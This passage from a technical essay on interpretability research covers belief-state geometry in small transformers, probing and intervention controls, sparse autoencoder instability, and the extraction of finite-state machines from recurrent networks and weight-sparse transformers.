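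That is possible because a transformer's final vector needs to encode only the next symbol's probabilities. But the fit to the joined layers also had much more freedom, since it could use at least 256 numbers per input and there are at most 2,046 binary inputs of up to ten symbols. The paper describes the shuffled and held-out controls only for the three-state source, so the evidence for beliefs that go beyond the next symbol is weaker than the evidence for the fractal.

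The network also didn't have to store beliefs in a linear form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the XOR stream perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Gradient descent happened to produce a solution that is easier to decode. Shai and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network uses its beliefs to calculate the next ones.

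### How attention builds a belief

Each belief in the table above is computed from the one before it. A transformer layer processes all positions at the same time, so it can't use its result for one position to compute the next. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what a single attention layer can do instead.

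Attention adds up contributions from earlier positions. The contribution from each position depends on the symbol there and can't take account of the symbols in between. The best available approximation starts from the long-run probabilities of the states and adds a separate correction for every symbol seen:

belief ≈ long-run probabilities + Σ (correction for each symbol, faded by its distance).

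A correction fades because the source may since have moved to another state. In a Mess3 source that leaves its state for each of the others with probability x, every further step multiplies the correction by 1 − 3x. One of the networks learned from a source with x = 0.15 that emits its state's own symbol with probability 0.6. The factor there is 0.55, and a run of As gives:

| Symbols seen | Exact belief in A | Sum of separate corrections |
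|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| A, A, A | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.808 | 0.872 |

The separate corrections overshoot. A fourth A is weak evidence when the observer already expects state A, but attention counts it at full strength.

Piotrowski and colleagues found that the trained network closely matched this theory. The attention weights fell off with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which symbols were present. The vectors that attention added pointed to the three corners of a triangle. The activations after attention formed a fractal that differed from the belief fractal. The next part of the layer, which processes each position on its own, turned that fractal into the belief fractal.

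A person can state what each step of the calculation means, so a small transformer isn't necessarily baffling. But someone who examined the network only after the attention step would find a regular pattern and could easily mistake it for the network's final estimate. The analysts could identify both patterns because they had derived each from theory.

Recurrent networks update one step at a time, but that doesn't give them discrete states. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs Emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), Torre and colleagues trained recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models and then reverse-engineered them. According to the summary in Abdullah X's *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), the networks reproduced the random jumps between states through continuous dynamics. A diagram of states and arrows can therefore describe a network's behaviour correctly without describing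 its mechanism well.

### Five hidden factors in one stream

Belief states become large when a source has several independent parts. Two parts with three states each have nine joint states, so a full list of probabilities varies in eight dimensions, because the probabilities must sum to 1. If the two parts stay independent given the symbols seen, each joint probability is the product of two separate ones. An observer can then keep one list for each part without losing information. Each list varies in two dimensions, for a total of four.

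In their 2026 paper *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent several sources jointly or separately. They ran five sources side by side. Three were versions of Mess3, and the other two had four symbols and a different kind of three-dimensional state. At each step they combined the five outputs into one of 432 symbols. The network received only the number of the combined symbol, with no label showing that it had five parts. The joint representation varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and the separate one in 5 × 2 = 10.

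Eleven dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the trained network's activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, but networks with 480 gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain why the network used a smaller representation.

Next, they held four of the sources' outputs fixed and varied the fifth to isolate the directions that respond to a single source. These directions were close to perpendicular for different sources. The separation appeared even in the table that converts each symbol into its first vector, before the first layer. Recurrent networks showed a similar tendency, but it was less clear in larger networks.

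They then broke the independence by replacing some of the combined symbols with random ones. After an implausible output from one part, an observer should suspect that the whole symbol was noise and trust the other four outputs less. Beliefs about the parts are now correlated, so storing them separately loses accuracy. Even so, the networks settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that number throughout training with 20 per cent noise, but with more noise they slowly added dimensions later and recovered the missing accuracy.

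Shai and colleagues interpret this as a general preference for dividing the world into parts. The form of the output probably explains some of it. A transformer's last step converts a linear function of the activation into log-probabilities. When the parts are independent, the probability of a combined symbol is the product of the parts' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each part. The last step can directly use a vector with separate components for the parts, whereas a full table of joint probabilities would first need converting. This explains the final layer better than the earlier ones, and it may not apply to models with other kinds of output.

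The result also qualifies Kumar and colleagues' finding that gradient descent produced disorderly picture networks, since here it produced an orderly internal code without any help. But both experiments used targets known to have a tidy solution, and the target here, with its five nearly independent sources, was about as tidy as a target can be.

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to parts that influence one another. Each part is an agent, a machine whose outputs become another agent's inputs. The division that Boyd and colleagues proved for transducers excluded such loops. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that an observer's beliefs about the agents stay independent if they start independent and the record includes all the agents' outputs. In one experiment, two to five agents passed symbols around a ring. With five agents, a joint representation would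 have needed 124 dimensions to reach the 95 per cent threshold, about eleven times as many as the network used.

Hiding outputs had the opposite effect. When the networks received only one of the two agents' outputs, the ideal beliefs required about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The dimension count measured in the networks rose in all ten comparisons, from an average of 16 to 27. The agents were no more complicated than before, but an observer who can't see what one of them did has to track how their possible states depend on each other. So a network's internal code may be hard to read because of what its training data leave out, and text leaves out most of what caused it.

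### Decodable does not mean learned

A probe is a tool that reads a chosen quantity out of a network's activations, and the linear maps above are all probes. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form simple enough for the probe to use, but training the network may not have put it there. A network with random weights also keeps most of the information about its recent input in scrambled form, and a probe trained on the right answers can unscramble it.

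X measured how large this effect can be. He built sources with four hidden states and six symbols, and varied their observability, or how clearly a symbol reveals the state. In the easy condition, three of the states emit their most likely symbol 72 to 78 per cent of the time. In the hard condition, no state emits any symbol more than 25 per cent of the time. He trained two-layer transformers from five random starting points in each condition and fitted a linear probe to the exact beliefs.

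The probe's R² was 0.925 in the easy condition, 0.849 in the medium one and 0.777 in the hard one. These scores look impressive on their own. The table gives the error of the decoded beliefs as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

| Observability | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols alone |
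|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The untrained network did about as well as the trained one, and a list of the last four symbols did better than both. These beliefs depend mostly on recent symbols, so the probe could compute them from almost anything that preserved those symbols.

X then asked whether the activations behave like states that follow one another. He sorted them into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state with the help of the true labels, and counted how often one cluster followed another. He compared the resulting transition probabilities with the source's own, again as a divergence:

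| Observability | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

The easy condition looks like a clear success when compared with shuffled labels. But only the medium condition shows a benefit from training over the untrained network, and it does so for all five starting points. X concludes that a state-machine description is credible only in some conditions.

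His networks had learned very little, however. With 1,200 training sequences, batches of 256 and at most 30 passes, each network received no more than about 150 updates. Training stopped once the error came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible. Calculations from the published probabilities show that in the hard condition, even knowing the previous hidden state improves prediction of the next symbol by only about 0.006 nats over knowing just the overall frequency of each symbol. The trained networks were 0.019 nats short of the best predictor, so they did worse than a fixed forecast that ignores the past. We therefore can't infer from the failure to find states in them whether a network that had learned the source would have any. In the medium condition, knowing the past improves prediction by at most 0.11 nats, so the networks had missed at least a sixth of the possible improvement.

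This largely removes the apparent conflict with the fractal experiment, where training ran for a million epochs. The fit there started out poor and improved with training, which serves much the same purpose as an untrained comparison. X worked alone with small networks and five seeds, and added the untrained transition control after fixing the main design. Even so, a high R² for a belief is hard to interpret without knowing what the same probe gets from an untrained network and from the raw symbols.

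### What interventions add

Even information that a network learned in training may have no effect on its output. Experimenters test for an effect by changing the activation that encodes the information and checking whether the predictions change.

X replaced the activation for one sequence with the activation for another. The output barely changed when both activations came from the same cluster, but changed more when they came from different clusters, by an extra 0.227 nats in the easy condition, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one. He also replaced activations with the centre of a chosen cluster and compared the output with the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state. In the medium condition, the right centre reduced the divergence from 0.385 to 0.188, while a wrong centre gave 0.394. In the hard condition, the right and wrong centres did equally well.

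These tests show that the clusters affect the output. He appears to have changed the activations after the second and final layer, where any change goes straight to the readout. If so, the tests can't show that the network uses the clusters to compute its next state.

Ehrlich and colleagues made a more selective change. They could read the beliefs about each of two interacting agents from the residual stream with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced only the part of the activation that held the belief about one agent, using the corresponding part from another sequence. The edit closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the network's original output and the prediction an ideal observer would make with that mixture of beliefs. Partial edits gave intermediate predictions, which suggests that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs instead of memorising separate cases.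 The method didn't work on every process they tried.

Another concern about all these experiments is that the networks were tested on the same kinds of sequence they were trained on. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, held some cases out of training. Their data consist of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol, the parent, has a positive or negative value with equal probability. Each of the other two, the children, independently takes the parent's value with probability p, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. Each context has its own six symbols. In one context, the network never learned from a case in which the parent came after both children.

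With p = 0.8, one positive child gives odds of 4 to 1 that the parent is positive. Two positive children give odds of 16 to 1, and two children that disagree give even odds. In log-odds, each positive child adds λ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and each negative child subtracts it. The ideal belief without a visible parent is therefore −2λ, −λ, 0, λ or 2λ.

The 45 trained networks, each with 4,051 weights, stored those five values using both one direction of the activation vector and the vector's length. Attention took a rough average of the symbols instead of a sum. The average of two positive children is the same as one positive child, so the belief direction had only three positions, for positive, negative and undecided. The networks stored the count of the evidence in the vector's length. When two children were present, other parts of their vectors partly cancelled, which shortened the whole vector. The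 network's final normalisation divides by the vector's length, so a shorter vector increased the belief's effect.

A linear probe for the sign of the evidence would have succeeded here, and a reader could have concluded that the network does not use the strength of the evidence. The analysts found the second half of the mechanism because they knew that the predictions depended on the count and looked for the cause. In the held-out cases the vector shrank only 67 per cent as much as in the familiar ones, so the networks' predictions were in the right direction but not confident enough.

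Their intervention is the most demanding of the three because it tests two predictions at once. Moving the activation along the belief direction should change the forecasts for both the parent and the missing child, in a ratio fixed by Bayes' rule. For example, if the belief in a positive parent is 80 per cent and p is 0.8, the missing child should be positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Mohammadpour and Franke found that the two forecasts moved together as the rule requires across the range they tested. This would be hard to explain if the direction merely correlated with the belief. The networks are tiny, though, and Mohammadpour and Franke say their results don't transfer directly to large ones.

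### Full-size language models

Natural text has no published list of hidden states, so nobody can repeat these experiments in the same form on a language model. Two studies come close, using different approaches.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose order is already known. They asked the open language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The days of the week and the months each formed a loop, while letters and ages formed open curves. The model's output probabilities formed matching curves, because when it gave Friday the highest probability, it gave most of the rest to Thursday and Saturday.

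They then moved the activation from one day to another. The output passed through the days in order when they followed the curve, but when they followed a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. This is causal evidence, from a model that people use, that the shape of the representation matters as well as its directions. But the model could read the weekday in the question, whereas it would have to infer a hidden state from noisy evidence. And the analysts chose a loop because they already knew that weeks repeat.

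Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried the harder task of finding belief states that nobody had specified. The procedure takes the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network's activations and groups those that span similar subspaces. It then looks for groups whose combined activity fills a triangle, or the equivalent shape with more corners. Each corner would represent a hidden state, and each point inside would represent a belief about which state the process is in.

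He first tried it on a small transformer trained on five combined sources of the same kinds as in the factored experiment. The procedure assigned a separate group to each source. With the best settings he tried, the R² between the groups and the true beliefs ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.61. Someone working on an unknown source couldn't tell which settings were best. Shai and colleagues, who had the true beliefs to fit against, had recovered all five patterns accurately. The comparison is rough because the networks and their training differed, but it gives some idea of how much accuracy an analyst loses by not knowing the true beliefs.

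In Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about 9 billion weights, the procedure produced 13 candidate groups. Levinson also formed groups at random, and three of those passed the same screening. He then checked whether the position in the triangle predicted the next word better than any single direction in the group. If one direction does equally well, the triangle adds nothing. Five of the 13 candidates passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three random groups did. (One table's caption says that a random group passed, but the numbers in the table agree with the text.)

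Levinson calls this contrast his central result, but it rests on only three random groups. If five of the 16 groups had passed for reasons unrelated to belief states, all five would have been among the 13 candidates about 29 per cent of the time. The test also compares a position with several coordinates against a single direction, so a group could do better by pooling several ordinary features. Levinson raises this possibility for the candidate with the strongest predictions. That candidate's corners had no description that another language model could apply reliably.

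Only one group passed the prediction test and changed the model's output as intended when Levinson moved the activation towards a corner. Its corners seem to stand for the first, second and third person in grammar. It scored 0.419 for steering, while one of the random groups scored 0.358. Most of the samples lay near the second-person corner, but that corner was so vague that the evaluating model couldn't recognise its typical text. Levinson describes his findings as preliminary evidence, which may overstate their strength. The study shows that one can search a language model for belief states, but it hasn't yet established that the model has any.

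The experiments on small sources are much stronger, and they succeed because the analyst knows what to look for. Knowing the answer gives the analyst the shape, the number of dimensions and the regression target, and lets them join several layers or examine a vector's length when the first attempt fails. Ehrlich and colleagues call finding beliefs without the answer the pivotal next step. This will be difficult because, as one of their own theorems shows, any process with two output streams can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, often in more than one way. An analyst who finds a tidy division of an unknown process would therefore still have to change the activations to show that the network divides it in the same way.

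## Extracting explicit models from networks, and training networks to be readable

An analyst who doesn't know the states of a process in advance can try to build an explicit model from a trained network, which is called *extraction*, or can change the training to make the network readable. Both approaches have measurable drawbacks. An extracted model may have low *fidelity*, meaning that it doesn't match the network closely, and a network trained to be readable may predict worse or need more computing.

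### From clusters to a machine

*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes a method that Giles and others had published in 1992. A recurrent network reads a string of 0s and 1s and accepts or rejects it. Its N hidden units take values between 0 and 1. The analyst cuts each unit's range into q equal intervals, dividing the activation space into q^N cells. Starting from the network's initial activation, the analyst feeds in a 0 and, separately, a 1, notes which cell the network moves to each time, and does the same from every new cell. Each visited cell becomes a state in a diagram, and each move becomes an arrow. When no new cells appear, a standard algorithm merges the states that behave alike.

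In their worked example, a network with two hidden units accepts all strings without three 0s in a row. With q = 3 there are nine cells, and the search visits six of them. The smallest machine for this rule has four states. Three record how many 0s the string so far ends with (none, one or two), and the fourth is for strings that have already broken the rule.

The extracted machine depends on q. Omlin and Giles extracted three different machines from one network, using q = 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified the whole training set correctly. They recommend choosing the smallest machine that does so. To test this advice, they trained 25 networks, each with eight hidden units, on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state machine. The table gives the average share of new strings that each model got wrong.

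| Length of test strings | Network | Smallest consistent machine | Other consistent machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The smallest machine was far more accurate than the network it came from. On strings of 100 symbols, the network was wrong about 4.6 per cent of the time and the machine almost never. Someone who wants to learn the grammar therefore gets a model that is both easier to read and more accurate. But the machine is a poor guide to the network itself, because the two must have disagreed on roughly 4.6 per cent of those strings. It left out the network's mistakes, which are what an auditor would be looking for.

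### Can the clustering create the machine?

In the 1993 conference paper *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that the cells may not be states. Two activations are the same state only if the network gives the same outputs after both for every future input. Clustering groups activations that are close together, but these can lead to different outputs later. Kolen ran a network with three hidden units from 1,000 starting points, all within a ball of radius 0.01. Their outputs began to differ at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth the points had spread over the whole region that the network visits. Using smaller cells delays this divergence but does not prevent it.

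Kolen also argued that the way an observer divides up a continuous system can determine what kind of machine results. One of his examples takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole part, so that 0.4 becomes 0.8 and then 0.6. If we start from a random number and record only which half of the interval it is in at each step, the record looks like fair coin tosses, and its ε-machine has one state. Kolen instead recorded which third the number is in. A number in the lowest third moves to the lowest or middle third, one in the middle third moves to the lowest or highest, and one in the highest third moves to the middle or highest, each with an even chance. This ε-machine has three states and a statistical complexity of 1.58 bits. The uniqueness theorem doesn't settle which machine is right, because it applies only after the symbols have been chosen.

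Kolen allowed one exception, which is that a network's actual dynamics may not matter if the network is only a means of finding a machine and is discarded afterwards. Omlin and Giles's results fit this exception well.

In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (1995), Blair and Pollack measured how often the problem arises. Their method resembles the construction of an ε-machine. It starts with two regions of activation space, accept and reject, and splits a region whenever the same symbol takes different points in it to different regions. If the splitting stops, the resulting machine matches the network exactly. In practice they had to round the activations to a grid, so they compared a coarse grid with a fine one. They trained networks with two hidden units and 17 adjustable numbers on seven small data sets that Tomita published in 1982. The table shows three of these networks, one of them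 at two points in training.

| Network | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | States in Tomita's smallest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 4, after 200 epochs | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after 400 epochs | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the number of states grows with the resolution, the network probably doesn't implement any finite machine, and any diagram of it partly reflects the grid. Three of the seven networks still behaved this way after 10,000 epochs. In network 4, the extracted machine shrank from 2,564 states to 4 between epochs 371 and 372, although the weights moved by only 0.004 and the network had already learned the training set. Blair and Pollack also cite Casey's proof that clustering succeeds, at a fine enough resolution, whenever a network robustly implements a finite machine. Kolen's warning therefore applies to only some networks, and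 we can't tell which ones from a perfect training score.

An incomplete machine can still support claims about all inputs. From the first few rounds of splitting, Blair and Pollack concluded that network 2 rejects every string ending in 1. Because of the rounding, this is strong evidence but not a proof.

A network whose hidden units can only be 0 or 1, like the turnstile network of the first section, always has an equivalent finite machine. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (Svete and Cotterell, 2023) proves that such networks can represent exactly the same probability distributions as finite unifilar machines. But a network with D units can have up to 2^D states, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 units. The paper also proves that if a machine's states have unrelated probabilities, a network that imitates it needs a number of units at least proportional to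 the number of states. A network can therefore be much smaller than a list of states only if the states' probabilities are related, and a better explicit description might use the same regularity.

### Questions and counterexamples

Kolen's definition of a state suggests another procedure, which compares how the network responds after two strings instead of where its activations lie. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this with Angluin's 1987 algorithm L*. L* checks whether the network accepts particular strings, proposes a machine, and requests a counterexample, a string that the network and the machine classify differently.

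Take a network that rejects any string with two 0s in a row, and suppose that the analyst doesn't know this rule. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so L* first proposes a machine with a single state that accepts everything. The string 00 is a counterexample. L* now tests each string both on its own and with a 0 added:

| String | Network's answer | Answer with a 0 added |
|---|---|---|
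| empty | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | reject |
| 1 | accept | accept |
| 00 | reject | reject |
| 01 | accept | accept |
| 000 | reject | reject |
| 001 | reject | reject |

There are three different pairs of answers, so the next proposal has three states. In the first, the last symbol wasn't a 0; in the second, it was a single 0; and in the third, the rule is already broken. This machine is correct, and L* found it without looking at any activations. Causal states are defined by the same comparison, using probabilities instead of accept and reject.

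Finding counterexamples is the hard part. Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed machine with a rough division of the network's activations into cells. When the two classify a string differently, they run it through the network. If the network's output differs from the machine's, the string is a counterexample. If it differs from the cells' classification, they split a cell. The cells therefore only guide the search, and every state in the final machine is based on the network's own outputs. This largely addresses Kolen's point about the observer's choice of regions. But a match between the machine and the cells doesn't prove that the machine matches the network on every string.

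The method worked well on networks that had learned simple rules. In 54 tests on random machines, with a limit of 30 seconds each, it recovered the exact target language 36 times. In Weiss and colleagues' comparison, Omlin and Giles's method didn't finish within 1,000 seconds, even with only two intervals per unit, and it often produced more than 60,000 states.

They also tried balanced parentheses, which no finite machine can recognise at every depth. Each counterexample increased the depth the extracted machine could handle by one, up to eight. One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Testing random strings for counterexamples reached a depth of only two in one network and three in another, and didn't find such errors.

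Extraction failed on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds the proposed machine had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what the network had learned. The attempt still exposed errors that the test set had missed.

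Other extraction methods also work with networks that predict language. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted state machines from a recurrent network with an algorithm that doesn't depend on the network's wiring or weights. It is harder to extract state machines from transformers, because the number of vectors they can draw on grows with every symbol, which leaves no single space to divide into cells.

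### The right behaviour with the wrong mechanism

A machine that matches every output may still describe a calculation that the network doesn't perform. The two-state machine for the Even Process updates its state at every symbol. A transformer could count all the 1s so far and check whether the total is odd. If the stream starts in state A, this gives the same answer, because every completed run of 1s is even. A transformer could also combine the parities of neighbouring symbols, then of neighbouring pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 symbols, while the machine takes 1,024 steps.

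*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) calls such solutions shortcuts. It proves that every finite machine has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It also finds that ordinary training produces shortcuts, which can fail on inputs unlike the training data.

The difference matters when someone intervenes on the network. If the network works like the machine, changing its state at step 500 changes its prediction at step 501. If it instead counts the symbols afresh at each position, changing the result at position 500 has no effect on position 501. An extracted machine that matches the counting network's outputs perfectly would still wrongly predict that the change has an effect.

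In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) show that many mechanisms can solve the same small task. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting. They turned each algorithm into 100 transformers with different weights and architectures, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

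To compare mechanisms, Sun and Toneva measured whether a model's activations were closer to those of its own variants than to those of another model. Their score is near 1 when the two models' activations can't be told apart and near 0 when the model's own variants are always closer. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. So activations can show that two models with nearly the same behaviour work differently, although the score doesn't identify either mechanism. Sun and Toneva also cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one *circuit*, the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, can fit several algorithms, and that several circuits can carry out the same algorithm.

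This task also shows how much readability depends on the form of the explicit model. A state machine that reads the numbers one at a time needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to record which ones have occurred, plus one for rejection. Few people could read a diagram of this machine, whereas the instruction "sort the list and check it" is easy to follow.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most current work on language models extracts features instead of states. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that describes each activation of a larger one as a combination of a few directions from a long list. For an activation a, it computes

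f = ReLU(Wa + b), â = Df + c.

Each entry of f, called a *latent*, gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D gives its direction. In its classic form, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f.

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activation, and the second penalises long descriptions. D's columns have a fixed length because the latents could otherwise shrink without limit. The number λ sets the trade-off. If a single feature is present with strength 1, the best f minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent is 0.9 instead of 1, and a feature with a strength below 0.1 is dropped from the description. Another type, TopK, doesn't use this penalty and keeps only the k largest latents.

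The random seed that sets a sparse autoencoder's starting weights affects which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. With 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. The same problem appeared in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders with the classic penalty were more stable than the newer TopK type, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

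For example, suppose that the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, much like the loop that the days of the week form in Llama. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly. If all four are rotated by 30 degrees, they can still reconstruct every point, with the same average penalty. Both sets score equally on the objective, so the starting weights determine which one training finds.

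The number of latents also matters. With four, the latents for a point on the circle add up to 1.27 on average. With eight evenly spaced ones and the best possible encoder, the average falls to 1.05, and sixteen would lower it further. A larger autoencoder therefore divides the circle into smaller pieces, and the features don't stop changing at any size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar dependence on size in language models. Larger autoencoders contained features that smaller ones had missed, and some features could be broken down into others.

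In theory, the uniqueness theorem rules out this problem for ε-machines, because their definition refers only to the process. An autoencoder's result also depends on λ, the number of latents and the seed. The difference is smaller in practice, since a machine estimated from a finite record also depends on the user's settings, and Omlin and Giles obtained three machines from a single network. An extracted model is unique only if it is defined entirely by the network's behaviour, and autoencoder features are not.

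Defenders of autoencoders have some evidence. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training runs were robust to the choice between two seeds. This is weak support, since two runs can be equally accurate and sparse with different features, as the circle shows. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by estimating how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart under another seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and make predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text. In an artificial model with known features, runs with different seeds found the same low-dimensional subspace but different directions within it, as with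 the circle.

Counting shared features therefore overstates the instability. An analyst can report the stable features and describe the rest as subspaces. But features with a small average effect may matter a great deal on rare inputs, which are often the focus of an audit.

X found a more basic limitation. An autoencoder didn't help him recover the transitions between states in his small transformers, even though the hidden states were known. He trained it for only two epochs, though, so a better one might have helped.

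Researchers also connect features into circuits, work that Barez and colleagues think resembles the automaton extraction of the 1990s. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method needs thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Another works on commercial models but needs a separate analysis for each prompt and doesn't fully explain the model's attention patterns. Gao and colleagues add that these circuits may partly reflect the chosen abstractions. Kolen made a similar point about clusters.

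### Discrete states by design

An analyst's categories may not match the ones a network uses. One remedy is to make the network compute with a fixed set of categories. Das and Mozer, in *Finite State Machine Induction*, did this with a recurrent network in the early 1990s. They assumed that the task requires a finite set of states and that inaccurate weights add noise to them. During training, the network learns both its weights and the clusters, and moves each noisy activation to the state it most probably came from. Nearby activations can't drift apart as they did in Kolen's example, because every step brings them back to the same point. Omlin and Giles noted that such networks classified new strings better but might be harder to train.

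Tamkin and colleagues (2023) applied a related idea to modern networks with *codebook features*. The network replaces an activation with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list, the codebook. According to X's summary, they could control the network's states on a task based on a finite-state machine. The network computes with these codes, so an analyst who lists them isn't imposing categories afterwards. But a layer that uses eight vectors from a codebook of 1,000 still has about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations, and nothing guarantees that a code has a meaning a person would recognise.

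### Removing most of the weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead of the activations. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. A unit with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

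To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. They did this by fixing as many units and channels as possible at their average values. They measured a circuit's size by its number of nonzero weights.

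Their measurements give the relation between sparsity, capability and circuit size:

- At equal loss on the training distribution, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one.
- With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse.
- With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a wider model had smaller circuits and also predicted better. It has more places to put the same number of connections.
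- For the same capability, sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones, both in training and in use.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals, one positive for any opening quotation mark and another positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Removing a circuit's nodes, by fixing them at their average values, badly damaged performance on its task, while keeping only those nodes preserved it. The circuits are therefore necessary and sufficient in this sense, although Gao and colleagues note that this way of removing nodes isn't a perfect test.

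Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In ten tokens of text, a flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. In 40 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.05, so the model closes a nested list with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then produced it in the full model. They also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets.

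The bracket circuit uses a shortcut instead of tracking nesting depth. A machine that did track depth would match the model's outputs on short lists but differ on long ones, so someone who extracted such a machine from short examples would have missed the model's error. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar capability, which suggests that studying the readable model revealed something about the unreadable ones.

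The circuits are less complete than they look in diagrams. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the network, of which the task uses 9. In the bracket circuit, the main channels have 283 connections, and parts left out of the explanation add another 1,217. Some nodes also have other functions elsewhere in the training data. A reader can simulate these circuits and locate a regularity in them, but can't yet check a claim about everything the model might do.

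*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later tested whether each nonzero weight has an explanation of its own. It examined Gao and colleagues' sparse coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and, for comparison, Pythia-70m, a small pretrained dense language model. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had their own explanations, but this wasn't true of the dense models.

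To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps, called bridges, between their activations. They changed the quotation signal in the sparse model and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark then rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second task, predicting when a line of code ends in a colon. Both models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

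### A law or a moving frontier?

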